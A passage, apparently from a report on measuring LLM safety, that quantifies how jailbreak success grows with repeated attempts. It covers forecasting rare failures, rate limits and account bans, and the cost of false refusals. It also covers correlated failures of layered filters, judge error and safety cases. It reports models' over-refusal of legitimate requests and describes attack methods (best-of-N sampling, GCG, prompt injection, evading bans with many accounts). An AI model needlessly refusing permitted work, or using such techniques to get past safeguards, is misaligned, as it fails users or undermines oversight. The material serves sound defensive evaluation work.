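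When Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts, their forecasts of the final share were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for models that ended up with a high share. Some measured curves also flattened artificially, because the program stopped working on a request as soon as the judge flagged an answer and did not resume if a reviewer later rejected that answer.

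A power law is surprising here, because for any single request the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that individual requests do behave this way, and showed that the very hard ones produce the power law in the average. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for instance, the share of goals not yet reached after k attempts is

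∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

After 100 attempts, about 1 percent of the goals remain. If every goal had a 50 percent success rate, practically none would. The goals that remain after k attempts are mostly those with a success rate below about 1/k. If the density of goals with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, the share below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b), which is the power law, because −log S is almost equal to the share that remains once most goals have been reached. This also explains why Llama 3 8B did not follow the law. Every request succeeded against it within the budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the curve.

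A forecaster can therefore estimate how difficulty varies across goals instead of extending a curve. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made 100 attempts per request and fitted a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. If α is the fitted parameter that describes the hard end of the distribution, then

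share remaining after N attempts = share remaining after n × (n/N)^α

With α = 0.4, an attacker who has reached 60 percent of the goals after 100 attempts will reach about 84 percent after 1,000 and 94 percent after 10,000. In tests on real attacks, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on the first 100 had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits the same kind of distribution even when testers make more attempts on some problems than others.

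Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random alterations from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* did worse than another attack on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Testing with one attempt per goal would therefore not have shown which attack was the greater threat over repeated attempts.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the exponent b is constant. He made 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests against two small Qwen models, and for one of them the exponent rose from about 0.1 to above 2 within the first 1,000 attempts. If this happens generally, a fixed power law fitted early will underestimate the attacker's success, as the 2024 forecasts did. Biroli's own model assumes fewer extremely hard requests than a beta distribution does. Fitted on 100 attempts, it predicted the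 share of requests that had not yet succeeded at up to 10,000 attempts and was typically off by a factor of 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 2 for the method of Feng and colleagues. The paper is a single-author preprint on models with at most 9 billion parameters, and most of its attacks added noise inside the model, which an outsider can't do to a commercial service.

Biroli's explanation of how such curves end should apply more widely. With a finite list of requests, the attacker eventually succeeds on all but the hardest one, and from then on the curve depends only on that request and drops exponentially. Earlier researchers had interpreted the drop as a change in how models fail. In Biroli's data, the drop came later when the list was longer, so it depended on how many requests the testers had collected.

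His results also depend heavily on the judge. One automatic judge flagged 4.4 percent of the answers as harmful and another flagged 0.3 percent. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 14 percent of the first judge's flags and 79 percent of the second's. Such errors distort the results more as attempts are repeated, because one false alarm is enough to count a goal as reached. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, after 1,000 attempts per goal it will report success on about 63 percent of the goals even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

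### What coverage at 100 attempts hides

Zhang and colleagues report coverage, the share of goals reached at least once in 100 attempts. Against Llama 3.1 8B without a defence, one attack reached 95 of 100 goals and another reached 89, although the first succeeded on 50 percent of attempts and the second on only 11 percent. Across three models, the first attack typically needed about two attempts per goal and the second needed between 11 and 25. By the hundredth attempt, both had reached nearly all the goals they were going to reach, so coverage could no longer show how many fewer attempts the first attack needed.

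A rate per attempt can mislead just as badly. In tests of 10,000 attempts each on another model, Gemma 2 9B, one defence stopped 99.8 percent of attempts and a second stopped only 95.6 percent, yet attacks succeeded on 12 goals against the first and 10 against the second. That difference is too small to be meaningful, but the successes were distributed differently. The first defence let through about 23 attempts, or roughly two for each goal on which attacks succeeded, while the second let through about 440, or 44 for each.

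An attack that works 44 times in 100 would have been hard to miss, so the second defence had probably already lost most of the goals it would lose to that attack. Goals reached only twice in 100 attempts suggest that the attacker missed others by bad luck. With 1,000 attempts per goal, the defence that stops more attempts might well lose clearly more goals.

A third defence paraphrases each request several times and takes a vote. On Llama it cut the success rate per attempt from 50 to 33 percent, but coverage fell by only two points. A patient attacker needs about one and a half times as many attempts but is otherwise barely affected. The effect was this small even though the experiment gave the defence the advantage of access to the original request behind the disguised one.

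The number of successes also depends on how success is defined. In one test with a defended Llama, the attacker reached 67 goals when any harmful answer counted and 24 when the answer had to contain usable details.

### Forecasting rare failures at deployment scale

So far k has been the number of attempts on each goal. A developer who has tested only a thousand queries also wants to know how bad the worst query will be among the millions a service receives. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) approached this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records.

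The method relies on the fact that a query the model refuses usually still has some chance of producing the harmful answer, perhaps one in a million. Testers can measure this probability by asking the query many times or, for a particular answer, by calculating it from the model's word probabilities. They then rank the queries by this probability and look at how it grows towards the top of the list.

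Jones and colleagues give a query with probability p the score −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the expected −log p of the highest-scoring query by the same factor.

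In an invented example, the top 1 in 100 queries has a probability of 10^−6 and the top 1 in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Continuing at that rate gives this forecast:

| Queries | Exponent | Probability for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

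A developer who had sent each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances, then used small samples to forecast the worst query in larger ones. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all the sample sizes they tried. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed must often have missed by a lot. For a safety decision, the rate of underestimates matters more. It was 34 percent for this method and 72 percent for a simpler one that fitted all the scores instead of the highest ones.

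Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. They correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time in 75 percent of cases.

These figures hold only when the test queries and the later ones come from the same source and nobody adapts them to the model's answers. Ten data points determine the line, so a different sample of queries can shift it noticeably. The largest extrapolation was a factor of 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work further out, but they had no way to check an extrapolation by a factor of a million, such as from 1,000 test queries to a billion.

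Whether testers can forecast larger values also depends on the shape of the tail. Baez, Frias and colleagues (2025) distinguish three cases in *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*. If the values have a fixed maximum, testers can estimate it and get a real limit. If large values become exponentially rarer, as Jones and colleagues assume for their scores, testers can forecast a limited period ahead. If the tail is heavier than that, much larger values remain likely enough that no useful limit exists.

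Baez and colleagues used the theory to decide when to stop a fuzzer that looks for programs whose running time reveals a secret. They predicted the largest difference in running time that further fuzzing would find. Their forecasts beat simpler statistical methods in 14.3 percent of cases and tied in 64.2 percent. They report no underestimates, but their worked example contains some. After 3,226 runs, the largest difference found was 69, and one version of the method predicted a maximum of 43 for the next 1,000 runs, with an interval from 36 to 50. The fuzzer reached 84. The forecast for 20,000 runs was better, with an interval from 48 to 99 and an actual maximum of 96.

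### One attempt and many in a system card

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports 99.79 percent resistance to hidden instructions, measured per query. In its tests with adaptive attackers, however, a whole series of attempts counts as one pass or failure.

A failure rate per query can't be converted into a success rate over repeated attempts without knowing how the failures are distributed across goals. The published failure rate is 0.21 percent per query. If every goal had that rate and attempts were independent, an attacker would reach 19 percent of goals within 100 attempts and 88 percent within 1,000. If instead the system always failed on 0.21 percent of goals and never on the rest, the attacker would reach 0.21 percent of goals however many attempts they made. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, attack success rose steeply between the first and fifteenth rounds, which shows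 that repeated attempts can reach many more goals than a single attempt, although those attackers also learned as they went.

A system card would show how success grows with repeated attempts if it reported the share of goals the attacker reached after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, using the same goals, attacker and judge throughout.

### Limits on attempts

A developer who can't lower p may be able to lower k. Companies can restrict how many requests an account sends and close accounts that keep trying to get past the safeguards. In the example with ten easy goals and 90 hard ones, an attacker limited to ten attempts per goal would reach almost none of the hard goals, while one with 10,000 attempts would reach most of them. The limit wouldn't protect the easy goals, because an attacker reaches half of them on the first attempt.

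Suppose the company limits each account to 100 attack attempts a day. Someone with one account then needs 100 days to make 10,000 attempts, but someone with 100 accounts needs only one day. A per-account rate limit therefore restricts an attacker only to the extent that accounts are hard to get.

Bans work similarly. Let b be the probability that a failed attempt leads to a ban. An account then succeeds before it is closed with probability

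p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

With p at 0.03 percent and b at 1 percent, an attacker with one account has a 2.9 percent chance of success, compared with 95 percent for an unrestricted attacker who makes 10,000 attempts. But an attacker who opens 100 accounts, one after another, also has a 95 percent chance. If the company raises b to 10 percent, the attacker needs about 1,000 accounts to have the same chance.

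Before the company uses a small k in its safety claim, it must show that the limit applies to each person, not just each account. It could ask testers to open as many accounts as they can by any means the threat model allows, and record how many attempts each tester makes before the company has shut down all of that tester's accounts. The average isn't enough, because the attackers who last longest do the most damage. If the company shuts out each of 50 testers within 100 attempts, up to almost 6 percent of similar attackers could still last longer, according to the exact version of the rule of three.

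A limit on attempts must also cover every way of reaching the system. If a cloud provider sells access to the same model with looser rules, attackers will go there. They can also practise without any limit on a copy or a similar model, then use their few permitted attempts on prompts that have already worked. The number of attempts, k, is then small, but the chance that each one succeeds, p, is much higher than the company's test suggests.

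A ban also comes too late if the attacker already has the forbidden answer. It blocks only later answers, so it helps a lot when an attacker needs help with many steps but very little when one answer is enough. For harms that require only one answer, the company has to count everyone's attempts together. If 1,000 people each make ten independent attempts, each with a 0.03 percent chance of success, any one person has a 0.3 percent chance of succeeding, but the chance that at least one of them succeeds is again 95 percent.

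## Testing the defence and its cost to legitimate users

Every defence, including rate limits and bans, also affects legitimate users. A filter that refused everything would have matched the company's real filter on the attack test, with no failures in 10,000 attempts. But it would have refused all 2,000 legitimate requests, while the real filter refused 30.

Most filters score each request and block those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests. In a hypothetical example, the scores of legitimate requests and of a fixed set of attacks both follow normal distributions, and the average attack score is three standard deviations higher. A better filter separates the two averages by four standard deviations.

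| Legitimate requests refused | Attacks missed, averages 3 apart | Attacks missed, averages 4 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.1% | practically 0% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| 1.5% | 20% | 3.4% |
| 0.1% | 54% | 18% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

Changing a filter's threshold only moves it up or down its own column. If a developer reports that a new version misses 4 percent of attacks instead of 20, the filter may be better, or the developer may have only changed the threshold, so that it now refuses 10 percent of legitimate requests instead of 1.5. An adaptive attacker would look for attacks with low scores, and so would get more attacks past either filter than its column shows.

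Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, combine the two sides into a single quantity for the developer to maximise:

V = (1 − λ) × security + λ × utility

Security can be measured as the share of attackers who fail, and utility as the share of users who finish their work without being blocked. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, represents how much the developer cares about utility. At λ = 0, refusing everything is the best policy. For the weaker filter in the table, the row with 10 percent refusals is better at λ = 0.5, and the row with 1.5 percent is better at λ = 0.9.

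Youden's J, a common measure, is the share of attacks stopped minus the share of legitimate requests refused, which amounts to choosing λ = 0.5. It is zero both for a filter that refuses everything and for one that refuses nothing. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare 19 models on 141 biology prompts. The models refused between 0.1 and 94.6 percent of the prompts. Grok 4.20 was best at telling the risk levels apart, with a J of 0.787, but ranked only seventh by how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65 percent lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the riskiest prompts.

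### Whose requests are in the sample

The company's false refusal rate was 1.5 percent, with an interval of about 1.0 to 2.1 percent. The interval accounts for chance variation, but not for any difference between the sample and what users will ask.

Suppose that 40 of the 2,000 requests were borderline, meaning legitimate but similar to something dangerous, and that the filter refused 20 of those 40 and 10 of the other 1,960. It then refused 50 percent of the borderline requests and 0.5 percent of the rest. If a tenth of real requests are borderline, the filter will refuse about 5.5 percent of all real requests, which is well outside the interval. A security researcher whose requests are half borderline will have about a quarter of them refused. If the sample had contained no borderline requests, the company would have reported 0.5 percent.

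Forty borderline requests are also too few. The 95 percent interval for 20 refusals in 40 requests is 34 to 66 percent, and that uncertainty alone puts the overall refusal rate anywhere from about 4 to 7 percent. If the company knows that a tenth of real requests are borderline, it can narrow the range to about 5 to 6 percent by sending about 880 borderline requests and 1,120 others, then weighting each group's refusal rate by its share of real requests.

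Researchers have built collections of borderline requests to test whether defences block legitimate users. According to Weidener and colleagues, XSTest used 250 handwritten safe prompts to show that models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. OR-Bench later expanded this to 80,000 prompts and found that models with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless prompts.

These older collections have become too easy. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten collections to six current models in August 2026 and found that the classic tests of false refusals were close to saturated. But models still refuse other borderline questions. Jordan wrote 60 that ask for an opinion, such as which institution of a certain kind deserves a particular criticism, and kept only questions that Claude Opus 5 had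 refused at least once in four tries. The nine models tested on these questions answered between 3.7 and 58.8 percent of the time. (Whether declining to give such an opinion is a false refusal depends on what the developer wants the model to do.)

Every model answered the same questions less often when they followed a harmless factual question on the same topic than when they opened the conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol's compliance rate fell from 58.8 to 41.0 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 24.7 to 0.7 percent. Tests usually send each prompt in a new conversation, so they can underestimate how often models refuse users.

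An overall rate can also hide a problem in some languages. *HealMed* (2026) counted refusals of medical questions in nine languages, with 400 answers per language. GPT-4o refused 0.44 percent overall, but 1.50 percent in Swahili and 2.00 percent in Zulu. Those two languages accounted for 14 of its 16 refusals. Counts this small give imprecise rates, and the eight refusals in Zulu are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.9 to 3.9 percent. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 percent overall and Gemini 3 Flash refused nothing, so a newer model may not have the problem.

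Testing a filter on a sample of real traffic avoids having to guess what users ask, but some of that traffic comes from attackers, so the share the filter refuses is not quite its false refusal rate. The sample also leaves out people who stopped using the service because it kept refusing them.

### Costs beyond a refusal

Pfister and colleagues, from the security company Lakera, studied attackers and users through a game called Gandalf, in which players try to make a language model reveal a password. In autumn 2024, 15,448 people sent 279,675 prompts against randomly assigned combinations of model, task and defence. Players could read each response and adapt their next attempt.

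To measure how often the defences refused legitimate requests, the researchers sent the defended models 1,000 ordinary prompts and 60 borderline ones written to trigger false refusals. With most defences, the models answered very different shares of the two sets. Because 60 prompts is a small sample, a defence that refused none of them could still have a false refusal rate of almost 5 percent on such prompts.

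Counting only refusals would miss some of the defence's effects on legitimate users. When the defence was a detailed instruction to protect the password, the model's answers to harmless prompts became shorter and their content changed. Pfister and colleagues regard this as a sign of worse answers, which is plausible, although a shorter answer isn't always worse.

They also tried ending a session after a fixed number of suspicious messages. With a limit of three, this stopped 75 percent of the attacks that the separate defences had all missed. With the company's filter, the same rule would end about 0.3 percent of sessions of 20 ordinary requests, each with a 1.5 percent chance of a false alarm. But it would end practically every session of 20 borderline requests, half of which set off the filter, so it could shut out an entire profession whose work involves such requests while hardly any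 other users noticed it.

Refusals also do more harm when a program depends on the answers. Weidener and colleagues describe automated biology research where a model directs a series of specialised tools and one refusal stops the whole process. If 20 steps each have an independent 1.5 percent chance of a false refusal, 26 percent of runs will not finish.

AgentDojo, a benchmark published by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2024, tests assistants that use tools. Researchers give an assistant tasks such as handling email, and plant an attacker's instructions in the material it reads. They measure how often the assistant completes the user's task without an attack, how often it does so correctly during an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds.

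Testing a defence requires measuring how many tasks the system completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. In a hypothetical example, an undefended assistant that reads email completes 80 of 100 tasks without an attack and 50 of 100 with one, and the attacker succeeds 30 times. The developer then adds a detector that stops the assistant whenever it finds a suspicious instruction. The attacker now succeeds only twice, but the assistant completes 75 tasks without an attack and five with one, because anyone who can send it an email can stop it from working.

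### What deployed classifiers cost

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations and added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four later systems. In the table, computing use is relative to the earlier design, and a serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

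| System | Computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 queries |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 queries |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 queries |

The earlier design judged questions and answers separately. The exchange classifier reads each answer together with its question, which makes disguises easier to recognise but costs more to run. The cascade saves money by sending everything through a small classifier and passing only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. If the small classifier costs a third as much to run as the large one and passes on a tenth of the traffic, the cascade costs 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43 percent, of what it would cost to use the large one throughout. The last system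 replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing its answer.

Most of the fall in refusals that Cunningham and colleagues emphasise, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, is a difference between two measurements of the earlier design, because their own version of that design refused only 0.073 percent. The units may also differ, since the 0.38 percent figure, from 2025, came from a sample of conversations and the 0.05 percent figure is a share of queries. If conversations averaged eight queries, refusing 0.05 percent of queries could affect up to 0.4 percent of conversations.

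The robustness results are less certain than they appear from the column of vulnerabilities. Even if the last system were as vulnerable per query as the earlier design, there would be about a 15 percent chance of finding at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities in its smaller share of the queries. The reduction in added computation is much clearer. If the earlier design still added about 24 percent, the last system adds less than 1 percent.

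Calibration has the same sampling problem, because thresholds that give equal refusal rates on one set of conversations can give different rates on another. The researchers set the thresholds of the earlier design and the exchange classifier so that each refused 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, one's refusal rate was almost twice the other's. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers it was compared with, although all had the same refusal rate on WildChat.

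The 0.05 percent figure comes from a trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. It does not apply to later models such as Fable 5.

### Layers that fail together

Developers often combine several defences and hope that one will catch what another misses. Multiplying their miss rates works only if they fail independently, as the earlier example of three safeguards showed. For two filters A and B, the general formula is

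P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

The second factor can be much larger than B's ordinary miss rate. Suppose that 2 percent of attacks are hard, and that each filter misses half of the hard ones and catches all the others. Each filter then misses 1 percent of all attacks. Even if the filters miss hard attacks independently of each other, a quarter of the hard attacks get past both, which is 0.5 percent of all attacks. That is 50 times the 0.01 percent obtained by multiplying the two miss rates. With a third filter of the same kind, 0.25 percent of attacks still get through, whereas multiplying the three miss rates would give one in a million.

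Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently and reported the experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss their work, and each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs.

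Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the number expected under independence at 127. One pair shows how far multiplication can go wrong. Version 8 failed 323 times and version 20, from the other university, failed 936 times. Independence predicts

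1,000,000 × 0.000323 × 0.000936 ≈ 0.3

joint failures. The actual number was 323, so version 20 failed every time version 8 did. Some of the shared failures came from similar mistakes on difficult parts of the problem. For example, more than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can form an angle while lying on a straight line.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. They found 429 joint failures where 115 were expected, and traced many of them to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced failures by about a factor of three. In a million tests, a single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three that decided by majority failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have reduced failures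 by a factor of more than 800.

Gandalf supports the same conclusion for AI defences. Pfister and colleagues combined a search for forbidden words, a model that checks the conversation and a detailed instruction to the main model. Everyone who reached the combined level had already beaten all three defences separately, but only 2.9 to 6.4 percent of them beat the combination, depending on the task. When the researchers sent the same attacks to each defence, only 14.5 percent were blocked by all three, so the defences often caught different attacks. Layers are clearly worth having, but multiplying their separate failure rates does not give their joint failure rate.

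Layers that use different information are likely to share fewer mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

Legitimate users are refused less often when filters make the same mistakes. Suppose any of three filters can block a request, and each wrongly refuses 1.5 percent of legitimate requests. Together they refuse 4.4 percent if their mistakes are independent, but only 1.5 percent if they always refuse the same requests. The developer can instead require two filters to agree before blocking, which refuses fewer legitimate requests but lets more attacks through. In the Gandalf data, the best rule often fell between blocking when any filter raised an alarm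 and blocking only when all of them did.

To measure the joint failure rate, testers have to send the same attacks to every layer and record whether each layer blocks them, even when another layer already has. This becomes impractical when joint failures are very rare. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) gives the example of three program versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. Someone who then assumed that the versions fail independently would calculate a joint failure rate of 3 in 100 million per hour, which is too low by a factor of more than 300.

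### What a repair invalidates

Repeating every test after a repair is safest, but any old results that the repair could not have affected remain valid. The table assumes that a filter always gives the same message the same score and stores nothing between messages.

| Change | What remains valid | What testers have to check again |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | Blocked attacks stay blocked | Legitimate requests that used to pass |
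| Looser threshold | Legitimate requests that passed still pass | Attacks that the filter used to block |
| Retrained filter | Other filters' scores for the same text | Both attacks and legitimate requests |
| New model behind the filter | The filter's scores for users' messages | All answers, and the filter's scores for them |
| New tool or instruction | Scores for text that stays the same | Tasks and attacks that could involve the change |
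| New judge | The stored answers | The judge's verdict on each answer |

If the developer has stored the scores, they can check a new threshold just by recalculating the results. This doesn't work for attackers who adapt, because with a looser threshold an attacker might have received an answer where the old filter refused, and built the next attempt on it. A probe works on the model's internal numbers, so the developer has to train a new one for each model.

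Rerunning the attack that prompted the repair is necessary but shows little, since the developer designed the repair to stop it. Testers also need new attacks of the same kind, preferably from people who haven't seen the repair. And they need harmless requests that resemble the attack, because a filter that blocks the attack may block those too. Anthropic's repair after the Amazon finding also blocked some everyday coding requests.

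*RefusalBench* is a useful model for such requests. Its prompts come in groups of three, which describe the same protein-design task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one from a toxin or an officially controlled organism. If a repaired filter starts to refuse the harmless version, the wording of the task is probably the cause. The company could write harmless counterparts to each attack it repairs the filter against. It would need to test 299 of these requests without a refusal to show with 95 percent confidence that the filter refuses fewer than 1 percent of them.

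Developers who use someone else's model may not know when the provider has repaired it. Eight of the nine models that Jordan tested had names that did not refer to a fixed version, so anyone repeating the experiment will test whatever version the provider is running by then.

### Choosing what to test together

Suppose the company offers its assistant in 360 configurations, made from three models, four thresholds, five sets of tools and six standard instructions. It has listed 480 pairs of harm and attack technique, and it sorts legitimate requests into 400 kinds by language, profession and sensitivity. An attack can be hidden in material that belongs to a legitimate task, so the result can depend on the configuration, the attack and the request together, which gives about 69 million combinations. Showing that each combination fails less than 1 percent of the time would take about 20.7 billion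 runs without a failure, or about six and a half years at 100 runs a second.

The company therefore has to test most combinations lightly or not at all. It makes sense to devote the largest share of the testing to the configuration that most people will use, with several independent teams of attackers and enough legitimate requests to estimate the false refusal rate. Adaptive attackers should also try the configurations that look weakest, such as the loosest threshold combined with the most powerful tools. For the rest, the company can use a combinatorial design that covers every pair of settings.

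Changing one setting at a time from a standard configuration is simpler, but it can miss pairs of settings that interact. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative instructions on five models. The refusal rate varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Claude models, and by between 26.7 and 86.7 points for the other three. Someone who had tried the instructions only on a Claude model might have concluded that their wording hardly matters.

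Covering every pair has limits too. Here are four configurations out of eight possible ones, with invented refusal rates:

| Model | Threshold | Search tool | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Loose | On | 2% |
| Old | Strict | Off | 2% |
| New | Loose | Off | 2% |
| New | Strict | On | 10% |

Every pair of settings appears once. The refusal rate averages 6 percent with the search tool on and 2 percent with it off, so the tool seems to triple refusals. But the same comparison gives equal reason to suspect the new model and the strict threshold. The new model might produce answers that the strict threshold handles badly, and the tool may have nothing to do with it. Testing the new model with the strict threshold and the tool off would show whether the tool contributes. If the refusal rate is still 10 percent, the tool is not the cause.

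Such a design can miss a problem that occurs only when three particular settings are combined. If the refusal rate were high only with the new model, the strict threshold and the tool off, all four tests could still show a refusal rate of 2 percent. Larger designs that cover every combination of three settings would find the problem, but they require more configurations and leave fewer requests for each.

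The company can also shrink the problem by selling fewer variants. If it offered two standard instructions instead of six, it would have 120 configurations and could test each three times as thoroughly for the same money.

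## Stating confidence and keeping it valid after release

The company still has to replace its draft sentence, "After extensive testing, we have found the assistant safe to deploy." Adding a confidence level won't be enough, because the conclusion could be wrong for three reasons. The testers' attempts may have succeeded less often than usual by chance, which is sampling error. The judge may have miscounted the failures, which is measurement error. Or the threat model may be wrong, in which case the testers measured how often attacks succeed for people unlike the real attackers.

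A confidence interval covers only the sampling error. Suppose that attacks of some kind really succeed 5 percent of the time, and that the judge catches 80 percent of the harmful answers but also flags 2 percent of the harmless ones. On average it will report

0.80 × 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 5.9%

With 1,000 attempts, a typical 95 percent interval runs from 4.4 to 7.4 percent, which includes the true rate. With a million attempts, the interval narrows to about 5.85 to 5.95 percent and no longer includes it. Neither interval applies to real attackers if they have a method that works 60 percent of the time.

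Testers can estimate the judge's errors by having people grade some of the answers, then adjust the result to account for them. Doubt about the threat model is much harder to quantify, because nobody has a sample of future attackers to compare with the testers.

### When two attack success rates can be compared

These errors can easily reverse a comparison between two systems or two attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Both rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and each must measure it accurately. A medical trial that reported three-year survival for one treatment and two-year survival for another would fail the first condition, no matter how many patients took part.

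Their main example is a study by Huang and colleagues of two attacks on an older model, Llama 2 13B. One attack varies the settings that control how the model chooses its words, and the study reported that it succeeded on 89 percent of harmful requests. The other, GCG, searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply, and succeeded on 31 percent. But the first attack collected 392 answers to each request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while GCG got a single answer per request. A request that draws a harmful answer 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of drawing at least one in 392 tries. GCG tries many strings during its search, so a fairer comparison would also have given it 392 answers, one from each of 392 strings.

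Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, collecting 49 answers per request at each randomness setting. The success rate of a single answer stayed at about 20 percent, except at the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random, because the harmful answers were spread across more requests.

Repeating an unaltered request can work nearly as well as an elaborate attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 tries per request, but sent the unaltered requests only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered request to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with highly random sampling, 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods reached 88 percent on that model, and most of the others stayed below 60. The judges were not identical,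 so this comparison is also approximate.

Two studies may also disagree about which requests are harmful. The 160 "harmful" requests in the study by Chu and colleagues included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the study's ten requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A high attack success rate on such a list may show only that the model answers reasonable questions.

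Using the same judge for both systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Suppose attacks on each system succeed half the time, and the judge correctly labels 80 percent of each system's answers.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers that the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers that it flags | 16% | 30% |
| Success rate that it reports | 46% | 60% |
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |

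System B looks considerably less safe, but the whole difference comes from the judge. In a similar real case, researchers testing Claude 2.1 noticed that their judges often mistook one kind of safe response it gave for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

If testers know both of the judge's rates for a system, they can correct the result:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

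For System B, this gives (60 − 30)/(90 − 30), or 50 percent. Testers have to estimate the two rates separately for each system and each attack method, because some attacks produce garbled answers that judges tend to misread.

Chouldechova and colleagues direct these criticisms at comparisons of rates. They accept that red-teaming is useful for finding examples of failure, and the way testers calculate rates does not affect whether an example is genuine.

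### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power deal with such doubts by writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Each broad claim is divided into narrower ones until evidence can support them directly.

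*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) discusses a claim that a developer would need at most seven days to notice a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline. Three narrower claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within another five, and they switch the model off within one day after that. If all three are true, the seven-day claim follows. A successful drill might be evidence for the third.

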